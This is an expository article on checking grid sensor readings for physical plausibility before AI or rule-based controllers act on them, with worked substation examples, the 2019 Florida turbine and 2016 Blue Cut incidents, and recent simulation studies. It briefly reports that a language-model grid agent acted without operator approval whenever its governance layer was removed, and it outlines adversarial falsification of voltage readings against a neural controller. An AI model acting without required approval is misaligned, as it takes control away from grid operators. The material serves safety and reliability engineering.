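# Physical checks on the measurements used by AI controllers in power grids

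## Grid controllers and the measurements they rely on

Physical checks on grid measurements compare the values a power grid's sensors report with what the laws of physics and the ratings of the equipment allow. Operators and control software rely on measurements such as the megawatts flowing through a transformer or the volts at a busbar, and when one of these is wrong, they act on a false picture of the grid. A person in a control room may well notice that a housing estate cannot be generating two megawatts at midnight, but software will miss the error unless somebody has written a test for it.

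A constraint engine is software that stores physical checks as explicit rules and lists the rules that a set of readings breaks. A reading is one value from one sensor at one time. How much the engine can do depends on how the readings are produced and how the controller downstream uses them.

### What a controller decides, and how fast

A grid controller is any device or program that turns readings into one of a few kinds of command. It can raise or lower a generator's output, charge or discharge a battery, or open and close switches to reroute power. It can also move a transformer's tap changer, which adjusts the voltage by altering the ratio between the windings. Whoever runs the controller need not own the equipment. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, owns no equipment for balancing it, so it instructs other people's power plants, storage systems and consumers to produce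 or use more or less power. On local grids, *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that cuts back solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps when a cable or a voltage nears its limit.

The time a controller has to act varies from milliseconds to minutes. Protection relays, which disconnect short circuits, follow fixed rules and act on local measurements within tens of milliseconds. Central software typically adjusts generators every few seconds to hold the frequency. A tap changer usually waits about half a minute before it moves, so that it doesn't respond to every brief change in voltage. The programs that choose the cheapest mix of generation run every five to fifteen minutes. Most of the AI controllers in recent work operate on these slower timescales. Hoppe and colleagues put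 the time for a decision at a few minutes, and *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a chain of AI agents that sets battery power and the curtailment of renewable generation every 15 minutes. In that time a computer can easily run thousands of arithmetic tests on its inputs, but someone can rarely drive to the substation and check the meter.

### A substation with three feeders

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. A transformer with a capacity of 10 MW brings power down from the transmission grid to a busbar, the common conductor from which three feeders, A, B and C, run out to customers. (Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes, but the difference does not matter for this purpose.) The feeders use 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0 MW. Another 0.2 MW turns into heat in the transformer and in the connections ahead of the feeder meters. A 2 MW battery beside the substation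 connects to the same busbar and is idle. The substation meter, on the high-voltage side of the transformer, measures everything that comes in:

substation = A + B + C + losses + battery charging

9.2 = 4.0 + 3.0 + 2.0 + 0.2 + 0

None of the feeders has solar panels, batteries or any other power source. The power flowing into each one is therefore its gross load, the power its devices use, which cannot be negative. If feeder C had rooftop solar, the same meter would measure net load, which is gross load minus local generation and battery discharge, and a negative value might be correct.

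Now an electrician replaces the meter on feeder C and connects it backwards. The customers still use 2.0 MW, but the meter reads −2.0 MW. A controller that adds up the feeder meters calculates a total of 5.0 MW when the actual flow is 9.0 MW, an error of twice the load on feeder C. As a result, it may overload the transformer.

### From the cable to the controller

If feeder C runs at 11,000 volts, its 2 MW load draws about 105 amperes in each of three wires. The voltage is far too high for an ordinary meter and the current is somewhat too high, so instrument transformers scale both down. A current transformer with a ratio of 200 to 5 reduces 105 amperes to about 2.6, and a voltage transformer reduces 11,000 volts to 110. The meter multiplies voltage by current many times in each cycle and averages the results, which gives about 500 watts at its terminals. It then multiplies this by 4,000,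 the product of the two transformer ratios (40 and 100), to calculate the feeder's load of 2 MW.

Several mistakes can make the reading wrong. A technician types in the transformer ratio, and if they enter 400 to 5 for a transformer of 200 to 5, the meter reports 4.0 MW instead of 2.0 MW from then on. A current transformer also has a direction. If its two leads are swapped, the current reaches the meter reversed, the product of voltage and current is negative, and consumption looks like generation. Each of the three wires normally has its own current transformer, so the meter reports −2.0 MW only if all three are reversed or the meter has import and export reversed. If the electrician swaps the leads on only one and the load is evenly spread, the meter adds 0.67 and 0.67, subtracts 0.67, and reports 0.67 MW. This is wrong by two thirds, but it is an ordinary load for a feeder, so the mistake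 is harder to find than if all three were reversed. A blown fuse in one voltage transformer also distorts the sum by removing one wire from it, and the meter reports 1.33 MW.

A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation, then collects the meter readings and sends them to the control centre, where the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system stores them and passes them on. Some units answer a poll every few seconds. Others send a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, which reduces network traffic, but then the control centre can't tell a steady load from a dead meter because it receives nothing in either case. Software can also misinterpret the values it receives. A program that mistakes kilowatts for megawatts is out by a factor of a thousand. If a meter stores −2,000 kW as a signed 16-bit integer, software that reads the same bits as an unsigned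 integer gets 63,536.

Lost data is harder to notice than garbled data. When a link fails, many systems keep the last value and mark it as old with a quality flag. If the next program ignores the flag, it treats the old value as current. Timestamp errors are also hard to notice. A system that stamps a reading on arrival, instead of at the moment of measurement, hides any earlier delay. Two accurate meters can give inconsistent readings if one reading is a minute older than the other and the load was rising.

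The table lists the usual faults, with what each might do to the reading from feeder C while its customers use 2.0 MW.

| Fault | Where it tends to arise | Reading for feeder C |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | Frozen meter; failed link whose last value stays in the database | 1.6 MW, hour after hour |
| Offset | Poor calibration or ageing parts in the meter | 2.3 MW, always 0.3 MW too high |
| Wrong scale or unit | Ratio setting in the meter; kilowatts taken for megawatts | 4.0 MW, or 2,000 MW |
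| Reversed sign | Swapped leads; import taken for export | −2.0 MW |
| Dropout | Failure of the meter's supply or of the link | No value, or zero |
| Stale timestamp | Slow link; clock error; time stamped on arrival | 1.6 MW, a quarter of an hour old and labelled as current |

Most of the values in the right-hand column would look normal on a control-room screen. The exceptions are 2,000 MW and −2.0 MW, which stands out only to someone who knows that feeder C never supplies power.

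Bahi and Masrur list much the same errors, but they study false statements that AI agents pass to one another, even when every sensor is working correctly. Their list includes wrong units, inverted signs, messages an hour or a day out of date, values swapped between two locations, and slow drift. Swapped values also belong with the sensor faults, because a wrong label in a database has the same effect. If B and C are swapped, the feeders still sum to 9.0 MW. Bahi and Masrur injected these errors into a simulation, so their list doesn't show how often each one occurs in a real substation.

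### Kinds of AI controller, and where they run

In the simplest arrangement, a machine-learning model only forecasts some quantity, such as demand or solar output in the next 15 minutes, and a conventional optimiser then computes the cheapest set of commands that meets the forecast. The clearest live example is in Switzerland, where the tool described in Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* monitors the balance between generation and consumption and activates reserve energy to correct it. According to the slides of Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a learned model predicts the imbalance and an optimiser divides the reserve energy needed among three products. The fastest, automatic product is also the most expensive on average, so a good forecast saves money by letting the operator cover the need early with the cheaper ones.

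The tool went live in May 2024 as an adviser, but operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the company brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. Since May 2025, the tool has activated reserves by itself while operators monitor it. According to Swissgrid's slides, it handles 96% of activations and has reduced the average forecast error from 81 to 51 MW. The slides project annual costs of 198 million euros, compared with 256 million under human operation. These are the company's own figures, but there is little doubt that the system has real control over reserve activation.

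The same slides describe a problem that sensor checks would not solve. From January 2026, a new pricing rule was to encourage market participants to run deliberate imbalances when these help the system. The forecaster was trained on two years of data from a period when participants had no such incentive, so it could not predict their response. The Autopilot might therefore correct an imbalance that the market was already correcting. An input unlike a learned controller's training data is called out-of-distribution, and it can consist entirely of accurate readings.

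A reinforcement-learning policy works without the separate optimiser. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in measurements and outputs commands. It learns by trial and error in a simulated grid, where its actions are scored and training adjusts the network towards higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and storage management as tasks to which researchers have applied the method. In a good example of the state of the art, Hoppe and colleagues took the layout of a real low-voltage grid in northern Germany, filled it with synthetic future scenarios, and limited the controller to measuring and controlling 10% of the connection points. A classifier first checks whether any limit is in danger of being violated, and the policy chooses what to curtail only if one is. With an accurate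 model of the grid, the controller removed 98.9% of the total violation magnitude, and measurement noise made almost no difference.

That last finding is limited by the kind of noise tested, which was random error centred on zero. Hoppe and colleagues derived its spread from the manufacturer's stated uncertainty, then scaled it up and down. This noise represents meters that are a little wrong in both directions, not a meter like feeder C's, which is very wrong in one direction all day.

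This controller has also run only in simulation, as have those in the benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025). Researchers worked with grid operators on that benchmark, which describes existing methods as struggling with hard physical constraints. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys several years of work on controllers that reroute power by switching and reports its own experiments on a 14-node test grid. It identifies the gap between such test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, the lack of safety guarantees keeps system operators from adopting reinforcement-learning control that uses many cooperating agents. Utilities do not publish everything they run, so a live reinforcement-learning controller may exist, but the research gives no reason to assume that one does.

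*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a language-model agent interpret a request, plan the work and call grid software to do the calculation. A verification step should then test the result against physical and operational limits before anyone sees it. The software does the calculation because a language model writes a wrong number as fluently as a right one.

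Agents of this sort are in daily use, but as advisers. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, an executive of the company that sells the system, describes one at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) that reviews requests to take generators and lines out of service. It reviews more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot whose benefits depend on the prototype meeting its targets. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) presents another agent that runs the analysis tools of a distribution control room and briefs the operators. Agents that would do more are at the research stage. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists an award for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" among those the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026.

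A system that only advises operators can still do harm with a wrong reading, because the operator who approves its proposal may be looking at the same false number. Of these systems, only the Swiss one can adjust equipment in response to a wrong reading without an operator's approval.

### Checks on inputs and checks on actions

"Constraint engine" is a descriptive term, not the name of a product or standard, and searching a library catalogue for it would turn up little of use. Engineers do the same work under older names. The everyday terms are "plausibility checking" and "data validation"; Swissgrid's slides, for instance, list missing plausibility checks among the problems with pooling small plants. In state estimation, which calculates the grid's most likely condition from many imperfect readings, the term is "bad-data detection". People who protect industrial plants against intruders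 often call it "invariant monitoring", where an invariant is a relation that holds whenever the equipment obeys physics.

All of these examine a controller's inputs, whereas much of the recent literature on safe AI for grids is about its outputs. An input check tests whether a reading can be true, while an action check tests whether a proposed command would break a limit or exceed the controller's authority. The two are easy to confuse because both may use the same equations and equipment ratings.

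Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built a strict example of the second sort in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, which describes a language-model agent that works on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The agent may call only listed tools, within a fixed number of steps, and it cannot change anything until an operator approves. Every number on the operator's screen comes directly from the grid software, never from the language model. These rules held in all 1,416 benchmark runs across four language models. Without the protective layer that enforces them, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The layer also checks for gaps in the data, which catches some dropouts. But Mylonas and colleagues note in a footnote that exact, repeatable computation does not make the inputs certain. For example, a reading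 from a reversed meter can pass through such a system with its unit, time and origin all correctly attached.

Bahi and Masrur find the same gap in safety filters, which change a proposed command as little as possible to keep it within the limits. These filters use the grid state and forecasts they receive without checking them. At the three-feeder substation, a filter that adds up the feeder meter readings would test each command as if the transformer had 4 MW more spare capacity than it does.

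Checking the measurements does not replace checking the agents' messages and commands. In the worst case of Bahi and Masrur's simulation, every measurement was correct, but a message from the dispatching agent contained a unit or scale error. The highest voltage on the feeder rose to 1.067 times its nominal value, above the limit of 1.05, and a test of the sensors would not have found the error. Their verifier compares the agents' statements and proposed commands with the measurements and a model of the grid. It reduced the highest voltage at the same step to 1.043, which it could do because the measurements were correct.

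## What controllers do when a measurement is wrong

Suppose the battery at the three-feeder substation has a simple controller that adds up the feeder meter readings to calculate demand. If demand is below 8 MW and the transformer has spare capacity, the controller charges the battery at 2 MW. If demand is above 10 MW, it discharges the battery at 2 MW. Between those values, it leaves the battery idle. With correct readings, demand is 9.0 MW and the battery stays idle. This is the right outcome because the transformer is already carrying 9.2 MW of its 10 MW capacity.

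With the meter on feeder C reversed, the feeder readings add up to 5.0 MW. The controller calculates that charging the battery would bring the transformer's load to 7.2 MW (5.0 for the feeders, 0.2 for losses and 2.0 for the battery), so it starts charging. The actual load rises to 11.2 MW, 12% above the transformer's capacity. Most transformers can tolerate that overload for a while, but the extra heat ages their insulation, and this controller will repeat the mistake every day until somebody corrects the wiring.

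The error also grows with the load on feeder C. If customers there start using 2.5 MW, actual demand rises to 9.5 MW while calculated demand falls to 4.5 MW. The calculated spare capacity is therefore largest when the real spare capacity is smallest.

Other wrong readings from feeder C have different effects on the same controller:

| Reading for feeder C | Calculated demand | Battery command | Actual flow through the transformer |
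|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 MW (correct) | 9.0 MW | Idle | 9.2 MW |
| −2.0 MW (meter reversed) | 5.0 MW | Charge at 2 MW | 11.2 MW |
| 0.67 MW (one current transformer reversed) | 7.67 MW | Charge at 2 MW | 11.2 MW |
| 1.6 MW (stuck value) | 8.6 MW | Idle | 9.2 MW |
| 4.0 MW (wrong ratio) | 11.0 MW | Discharge at 2 MW | 7.2 MW |

The harm a wrong reading does depends on which side of the controller's thresholds it puts the total, and hardly at all on how implausible it looks. A reading of 0.67 MW is an ordinary load for a feeder, but it causes the same overload as −2.0 MW. A check that rejected only negative loads would therefore have prevented only one of the two overloads. The stuck value has no effect today. The doubled value drains the battery unnecessarily, so the battery may be empty when a real peak arrives.

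### The Florida steam turbine

In the early hours of 11 January 2019, power began to swing back and forth across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that serves most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains. Each swing took about four seconds, and the swings continued for 18 minutes. According to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), they came from one bad voltage connection at a power plant in Florida. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids.)

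The plant had four gas turbines, whose waste heat made steam for a fifth. The problem was in the steam turbine's controls. The electrical load on a generator acts as a brake. If the load suddenly disappears while steam keeps flowing, the shaft speeds up and can destroy the machine. To prevent this, a power-load imbalance control compares the steam flowing into the turbine with the electrical power leaving the generator. If they differ by more than 20%, it closes the intercept valves, cutting off steam to part of the turbine.

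The electrical power reading depended on a voltage transformer in a cabinet drawer. One of its three phases had a poor connection, probably because vibration had slowly shifted the drawer, and that night the contact opened completely. The generator was producing normally, but the slides of NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Informational Webinar* (2019) put the reading at two thirds of the actual output. As with the blown fuse on feeder C, losing one phase removed a third of the reading, well over the 20% threshold.

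So the control shut the valves. Output fell quickly, and the mismatch disappeared because steam flow and electrical power were now both close to zero. After about four seconds a timer released the valves and output climbed again. The reading was still a third too low, so the control shut the valves again, and the cycle repeated until the plant's staff stopped it. The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough.

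A swing of that size would normally matter only nearby. But generators in different parts of a large grid naturally swing against each other at certain frequencies, like weights joined by springs. One of these frequencies in the Eastern Interconnection is 0.24 to 0.25 Hz, which matches the four-second cycle (0.25 Hz), and Florida is one of the places where that natural swing is strongest. The resonance could have been worse if the natural swing had not been well damped. NERC still found swings of about 50 MW as far away as New England. On one 230 kV busbar, the voltage swing grew from about 4 to 8 kV although the swing at the plant stayed constant, and NERC's analysts could not explain the growth.

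The false reading looked plausible on its own. Steam turbines often run at two thirds of full output, so no upper or lower limit on the power reading would have rejected it. Only a comparison with other quantities could show that it was wrong, and the control did make one. It checked the readings against a physical invariant, that the power going in must match the power coming out, and correctly found that they violated it. But its designers had assumed that any imbalance would be in the turbine, so the control responded to a wiring fault by shutting valves. The shaft speed could have shown that the load was still there, because a generator that has really lost a third of its load speeds up while the steam keeps flowing, and this one was still turning in step with the grid.

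The plant had three redundant transducers that each calculated the power, and its control system accepted a value if at least two of them agreed. But all three took their voltage from the same transformer, so they produced matching wrong values and the control system accepted them. This kind of voting protects against a broken transducer, but not against a fault in something the transducers share.

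The protection relays had their own voltage transformers. They measured normal voltages, so they did not trip the generator or act to stop the oscillation. The plant therefore had a correct voltage measurement for all 18 minutes, but no part of the control system compared it with the failed one. A simple comparison would probably have revealed the missing phase within seconds. NERC recommended that turbine controls not depend on a single voltage or current measurement.

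It took people 18 minutes to solve the problem because the symptoms suggested several possible causes. The operators received alarms about the turbine's thrust position and a loss of voltage sensing, but could not see the alarm indicating that the imbalance control was active. While they looked for the cause, the organisation that balances the area's power kept calling to ask what was happening. The plant's superintendent finally shut the turbine down. Elsewhere, operators had taken several generators off automatic control, and some were considering shutting down larger ones for safety. The hotline between control centres was out of order, and nobody confirmed the source until hours later. According to NERC's slides, the cycling damaged the intercept valves and the turbine was out of service for several weeks.

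Odd spikes in the plant's power readings had been a warning sign since August 2018, but they appeared only once every few weeks and were easy to dismiss as brief losses of signal.

### The Blue Cut fire and a frequency of 57 Hz

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of transmission lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits. The protection equipment cleared each one normally, within a few hundredths of a second. But at 11:45, after one of the short circuits, solar plants across the region cut their output by 1,178 MW, even though none of them had lost its connection to the grid.

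NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the lost solar generation, or roughly 60%, to inverters that miscalculated the frequency. Another 450 MW or so was lost when inverters correctly measured a voltage below 90% of normal and paused, as they were set to do. Roughly 100 MW more was lost when inverters tripped on an overcurrent that the manufacturers had yet to explain. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total.)

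An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current that has to match the grid's. A phase-locked loop, a circuit or program that follows the angle of the voltage wave, keeps the two in step. It also calculates the frequency from how fast that angle advances. When a fault connects two of the three conductors, their voltages are pulled towards each other and the angle jumps. Over a short enough time, the calculation cannot distinguish a jump in angle from a change in frequency:

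frequency error = jump in degrees ÷ (360 × measuring time in seconds)

If the inverter measures over one cycle of a 60 Hz grid, or 1/60 of a second, a backward phase jump of 18 degrees gives an error of −3 Hz, so the inverter calculates 57 Hz. These inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below. The setting came from a reliability standard whose table listed an "instantaneous trip" at that frequency. The manufacturer had read this as a requirement to disconnect, but the standard only permitted it.

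The actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, and it could not have reached 57 Hz so quickly. Frequency is tied to the speed of the large turbines and generators that turn in step across the grid, and slowing them down means taking energy out of them. A typical machine stores several seconds' worth of its full output as rotation; four seconds is a reasonable round figure. At 57 Hz it turns 5% more slowly than at 60 Hz. Rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, so the machine has lost 1 − (57/60)² of its energy, or 9.75%. At full output that takes:

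0.0975 × 4 seconds = 0.39 seconds

If every turbine on the grid lost its steam at once and customers went on using full power, the frequency would take about 0.4 seconds to fall to 57 Hz. The inverters acted in 10 milliseconds. If half of the grid's power came from solar panels and other sources without rotating mass, the fall would take about 0.2 seconds, still about 20 times as long as the inverters took to act. In real disturbances, the frequency falls much more slowly. In a similar event in October 2017, the western grid lost 937 MW of solar generation, and the frequency took 3.3 seconds to reach its lowest point of 59.878 Hz.

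The inverters' sensors correctly measured a jump in the angle of the voltage, but the inverters calculated the frequency from it over too short a time. The manufacturer fixed this by adding a five-second delay before an inverter disconnects for low frequency. The delay works because a jump in angle is over in a fraction of a second, while a real fall in frequency lasts longer.

The delay prevented trips caused by the frequency error, but not other trips. NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) found that more than 6,200 MW of solar generation had been susceptible to the error, 37% of the inverter capacity that owners reported. (WECC is the regional reliability body for the western grid.) By the October 2017 event, the manufacturer had corrected over 97% of its transmission-connected inverters in the Californian operator's area,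 and none tripped on frequency. Most of the inverters that did trip had made a similar mistake with voltage, comparing a spike of less than a quarter of a cycle with a limit meant for averaged voltage. Plants have since continued to drop out after faults. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists a loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power on 25 March 2024.

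The Florida turbine control and the Californian inverters used fixed thresholds and timers that engineers had written down, not machine learning. Investigators could therefore trace each step from the reading to the action, and anyone who had known the false value in advance could have predicted the response.

### Why a learned controller is less predictable

Training makes a neural network's outputs good on the inputs it contains and leaves the outputs on other inputs largely to chance. A miniature policy for the battery shows how. Suppose feeders A and B are steady, C is the reading from feeder C in megawatts, and a positive command means charging:

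command = 2.5 − C + k × max(0, −C)

The expression max(0, −C) equals the size of C when C is negative, and is zero otherwise. Many neural networks consist largely of units like this. Training is supposed to adjust k, but if every training example has a positive load, the last term is always zero and k has no effect on the score, so k stays at its random starting value.

With a correct reading of 2.0 MW, the policy orders 0.5 MW of charging, whatever k is. If the meter is reversed and the reading is −2.0 MW, the command becomes 4.5 + 2k. When k is 0, the policy orders 4.5 MW of charging, and the battery charges at its maximum of 2 MW. When k is −3, the policy orders 1.5 MW of discharging. These two policies performed identically in training, and no test on correct load readings could distinguish them. A real network has many thousands of adjustable values, and designers usually cap its commands,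 but a cap only limits the size of a wrong command and does not prevent it.

Physically impossible readings are especially likely to fall outside the training data. Most of these controllers learn in a simulator that calculates every reading by solving the equations of the grid, so a feeder that only consumes power never has a negative load unless someone adds the error on purpose. Hoppe and colleagues, for example, trained their curtailment controller without measurement noise. They also excluded any situation with a voltage below 80% or above 120% of its nominal value, because they expected protection equipment to handle those. This is sensible for a study of congestion, but the controller never encountered the zero reading that a failed voltage transformer might produce.

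A bad reading can also go on affecting decisions after the meter has recovered. Many forecasts carry information over from one reading to the next. Take a simple one that updates every 15 minutes:

new forecast = 0.8 × old forecast + 0.2 × latest reading

A single reading of −2.0 MW in place of 2.0 MW is an error of 4 MW, so it lowers the forecast by 0.8 MW. Each correct reading after that removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the error falls below 0.1 MW after ten more readings, or two and a half hours. A forecast that uses the load at the same time yesterday recovers at once but repeats the error a day later. Some neural networks carry an internal memory from step to step, and how long an error stays there depends on what the network learned. The error may fade within minutes, but this is not guaranteed.

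The effects of a wrong measurement can also persist in the grid itself. Fifteen minutes of mistaken charging puts 0.5 MWh into the battery, and the energy is still there when the meter is working again. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) gives its controller the present voltages, the batteries' state of charge and the previous settings of the equipment it controls. After one wrong decision, the next inputs can be accurate and still describe a situation that the controller would not otherwise have created.

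### Experiments with corrupted inputs

Three simulation studies from 2026 measured what happens when a learned grid controller gets bad or unfamiliar inputs. Their results differ widely, mainly because the studies corrupted the inputs in different ways.

Random errors did the least harm. Hoppe and colleagues simulated a year in 15-minute steps and kept a fifth of the situations for testing. With noise at the level the meters' manufacturer specifies, the controller reduced violations by 98.8% instead of 98.9%, although the classifier that looks for violations missed 1.2% of them, up from 0.3%.

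A slightly wrong model of the grid was much more damaging. The researchers altered the resistance, reactance and capacitance of every line by random amounts, typically about 5%, trained the controller on the altered grid and tested it on the original. The controller then removed only 79.6% of the violation magnitude, and the classifier missed 9.2% of violations. The altered grid seems to have had slightly higher minimum voltages than the original, so the controller consistently curtailed too little. The errors in this test were in the grid model, but a meter that is always wrong in the same direction could have a similar effect.

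Chung and Zhang studied deliberate falsification of voltage readings. Their controller sets inverters, capacitors, tap changers and batteries once an hour to keep voltages within limits. A hypothetical attacker could change each reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage and knew the controller's neural network in full, so it could calculate which combination of changes would do the most damage. With correct readings, the simulation recorded 650 voltage violations, or 0.54 per hour. Violations rose to 3,000 when the attacker calculated the changes in one step, and to 5,437 when it refined them over 20 steps.

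The pattern of changes across many meters, not their size, explains the difference. Only 44% of the changes in the more damaging attack were as large as the rules allowed, compared with 92% in the one-step attack. A check of each reading by itself would have accepted many of the false values, since a voltage reading of 0.95 where the true value is 1.0 would pass any sensible limit. However, a broken meter's errors aren't chosen to do the most damage, and few attackers would have a complete copy of the controller, so the 5,437 violations are closer to a worst case than to what a faulty sensor would cause. Chung and Zhang propose including such falsified readings in training, and they report that this keeps voltages stable under attack.

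*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026, who is not Chung's co-author) reports the widest range of tests. This preprint also simulates a learned controller for generators, batteries, capacitors and tap changers, first on a 20 kV network and then on a low-voltage network with 907 connection points. Some tests corrupted the readings with random noise or falsified values but left the grid unchanged. Others kept the readings accurate and changed the conditions, with surges in load, sudden losses of solar power, household consumption from London and weather records new to the controller.

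Zhang's aim was to detect when the controller was out of its depth. Alongside the network that chooses commands, he trained several others, called critics, to predict how well each command would turn out. Every critic starts from different random values, so they tend to agree where the training data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere, like copies of the small battery policy that happened to start with different values of k. The disagreement serves as a warning score:

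score = average of (distance between one prediction and the mean prediction)²

Each prediction is a whole range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the distance measures how far apart two such ranges are.

On the 20 kV network, the score rose above its normal level in every unfamiliar condition, slightly for mild changes and much more for strong noise, the London loads and the new weather data. It also generally rose as the attacker refined the falsified readings. On the low-voltage network, Zhang compared the score with four standard methods of novelty detection, which measure how far an input lies from the training data. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar day, the best version of his score ranked the unfamiliar one higher 98.6% of the time. The standard methods did so 96.7% to 97.7% of the time, so the added complexity of his score improved the detection of unfamiliar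 conditions only slightly.

The methods differed much more in predicting harm. Zhang ranked the unfamiliar days by how badly the controller performed and correlated that ranking with the ranking by each score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For lost performance, the correlation was 0.61 for his score and between −0.22 and −0.16 for the standard methods. For violations of grid limits, it was 0.46 for his score and 0.04 to 0.11 for the others. Standard novelty detectors could therefore identify unfamiliar days, but they gave almost no information about how badly the controller would perform on them.

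This is one author's simulation, and the standard methods' results varied a lot from one trained controller to another. The design is also vulnerable to false readings. When the score is high, an optimiser takes over from the learned controller, but it uses the same inputs, so if a meter is wrong, it optimises for the wrong grid conditions.

The three studies used only noise or falsified values of limited size, so they do not show what a learned controller does when a meter is reversed, frozen or off by a factor of a thousand. An operator who wanted to know would have to test the controller in question with those faults.

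### Unfamiliar is not the same as impossible

Zhang's score rises both when a reading is false and when it is true but unusual. For an operator, these cases call for opposite responses. A false reading should not influence the controller at all, whereas a true reading of an exceptional load may be the most important information of the day. Novelty detection asks whether an input resembles the training data, and a physical check asks whether the grid could have produced it. The three-feeder substation has an example of every combination:

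| | Physically possible | Physically impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Someone had already swapped the database labels of feeders B and C when the operator collected the training data, so B has always read about 2.0 MW and C about 3.0 MW. Both checks accept the readings. | The meter on feeder C was already reversed when the operator collected the training data, which are full of values near −2.0 MW. Only the physical check rejects the reading. |
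| **Unfamiliar** | A heatwave raises the load on feeder C to 2.8 MW, more than on any day in the training data. Only the novelty detector reacts, and the reading is correct. | An electrician reverses the meter on feeder C after training. Both checks reject the reading of −2.0 MW. |

If an operator treated every unfamiliar reading as a sensor fault, the heatwave would cause the most trouble. The system would discard the 2.8 MW reading just as the transformer reached its 10 MW limit. The new Swiss pricing rule belongs in the same cell of the table because the measurements stayed accurate and only the market's behaviour changed.

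The reversed meter in the training data is a realistic case, because wiring mistakes can go unnoticed for months. A controller trained on the utility's own records learns the reversed readings as normal. It may even perform well, because it has learned what −2.0 MW means on that feeder. Problems start when somebody repairs the meter. The reading changes to 2.0 MW, which is correct and physically possible but unlike the readings the controller was trained on.

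A good novelty detector could learn the physics by itself, as long as the grid stays the same. If the substation meter has always matched the feeders plus losses, a detector that compares all the meters will detect when they stop matching. But suppose the battery was idle throughout the training period. On the first day it charges, the substation meter reads 2 MW more than the feeders and losses account for, and the detector raises an alarm although nothing is wrong. The balance equation still holds because it has a term for battery charging. Zhang also warns that with very many measurements, all inputs tend to look about equally far apart, which makes distance a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is. His results suggest that this is not always a serious problem, since the distance-based methods detected unfamiliar days well.

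The false Florida reading shows that a value can move between the table's columns depending on which other measurements are available. Two thirds of the turbine's output was possible on its own, and probably familiar, but it was impossible given the steam flow and steady shaft speed. Similarly, feeder C's reading of 0.67 MW passes any test of a single feeder's load, but the feeders and losses then add up to 7.87 MW while the substation meter reads 9.2 MW. The swapped labels are harder to detect because the total remains correct. The battery controller still makes no mistake, but a controller that limits car charging to protect feeder B's cable would use a load that is 1 MW too low.

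## Which readings are physically impossible

The reading of −2.0 MW on feeder C is impossible only because nothing on that feeder produces power. With generation or storage on the feeder, its net load could fall below zero, but only so far:

lowest net load = lowest gross load − highest generation − highest battery discharge

Suppose the customers on feeder C install 3 MW of solar panels. At noon on a mild Sunday they use 1 MW while the panels generate 3 MW, and a correctly wired meter reads −2.0 MW. At midnight the panels produce nothing, so the same reading is impossible unless the feeder also has storage or another generator. Lifts and electric trains that brake by running their motors as generators count too, but they usually add very little power to a whole feeder.

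A check on feeder C therefore depends on what equipment is on the feeder and whether the sun is up, and the meter supplies neither fact. The utility keeps a register of installations, but it goes out of date when someone adds a battery without reporting it. The program has to work out whether the sun is up from the time. Noon in Adelaide is 02:30 or 01:30 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), depending on the season, so if the program treats UTC as local time, it would reject a correct midday reading because it seems to come from the middle of the night.

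If the operator also measures the solar output, it can add that output to the net load and check the gross load directly. On a cloudy day when the panels produce 1.5 MW, a net load of −2.0 MW implies a gross load of −0.5 MW, which is impossible. Without that measurement, the operator knows only the difference between load and generation. pv magazine's *Sun’s out, load’s gone* (2026) describes this effect across Australia, where midday demand on the main grid has fallen. Customers still use the energy, but they now generate it on their own side of the meter, where it isn't visible to the market.

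### Negative values from working meters

The meaning of a minus sign depends on which direction counts as positive. In the substation equation, battery charging is positive, like a load, but the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects hourly figures from grid operators, treats it as negative generation. In an example from the EIA (2022) instructions, a solar plant generates 20 MWh in an hour, of which 3 MWh charges a battery, 12 MWh serves customers and 5 MWh goes to a neighbouring area. The operator reports −3 MWh for the battery, 17 MWh of net generation and 12 MWh of demand. Operators who can't separate the charging may instead report 20 MWh of generation and 15 MWh of demand.

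Both versions balance, since 17 = 12 + 5 and 20 = 15 + 5. But a program that took generation from one and demand from the other would find 3 MWh missing, even though every meter was correct. The same instructions allow negative net generation when a plant's own equipment uses more electricity than its generators produce, as when a plant has shut down for the night but still runs pumps and lights.

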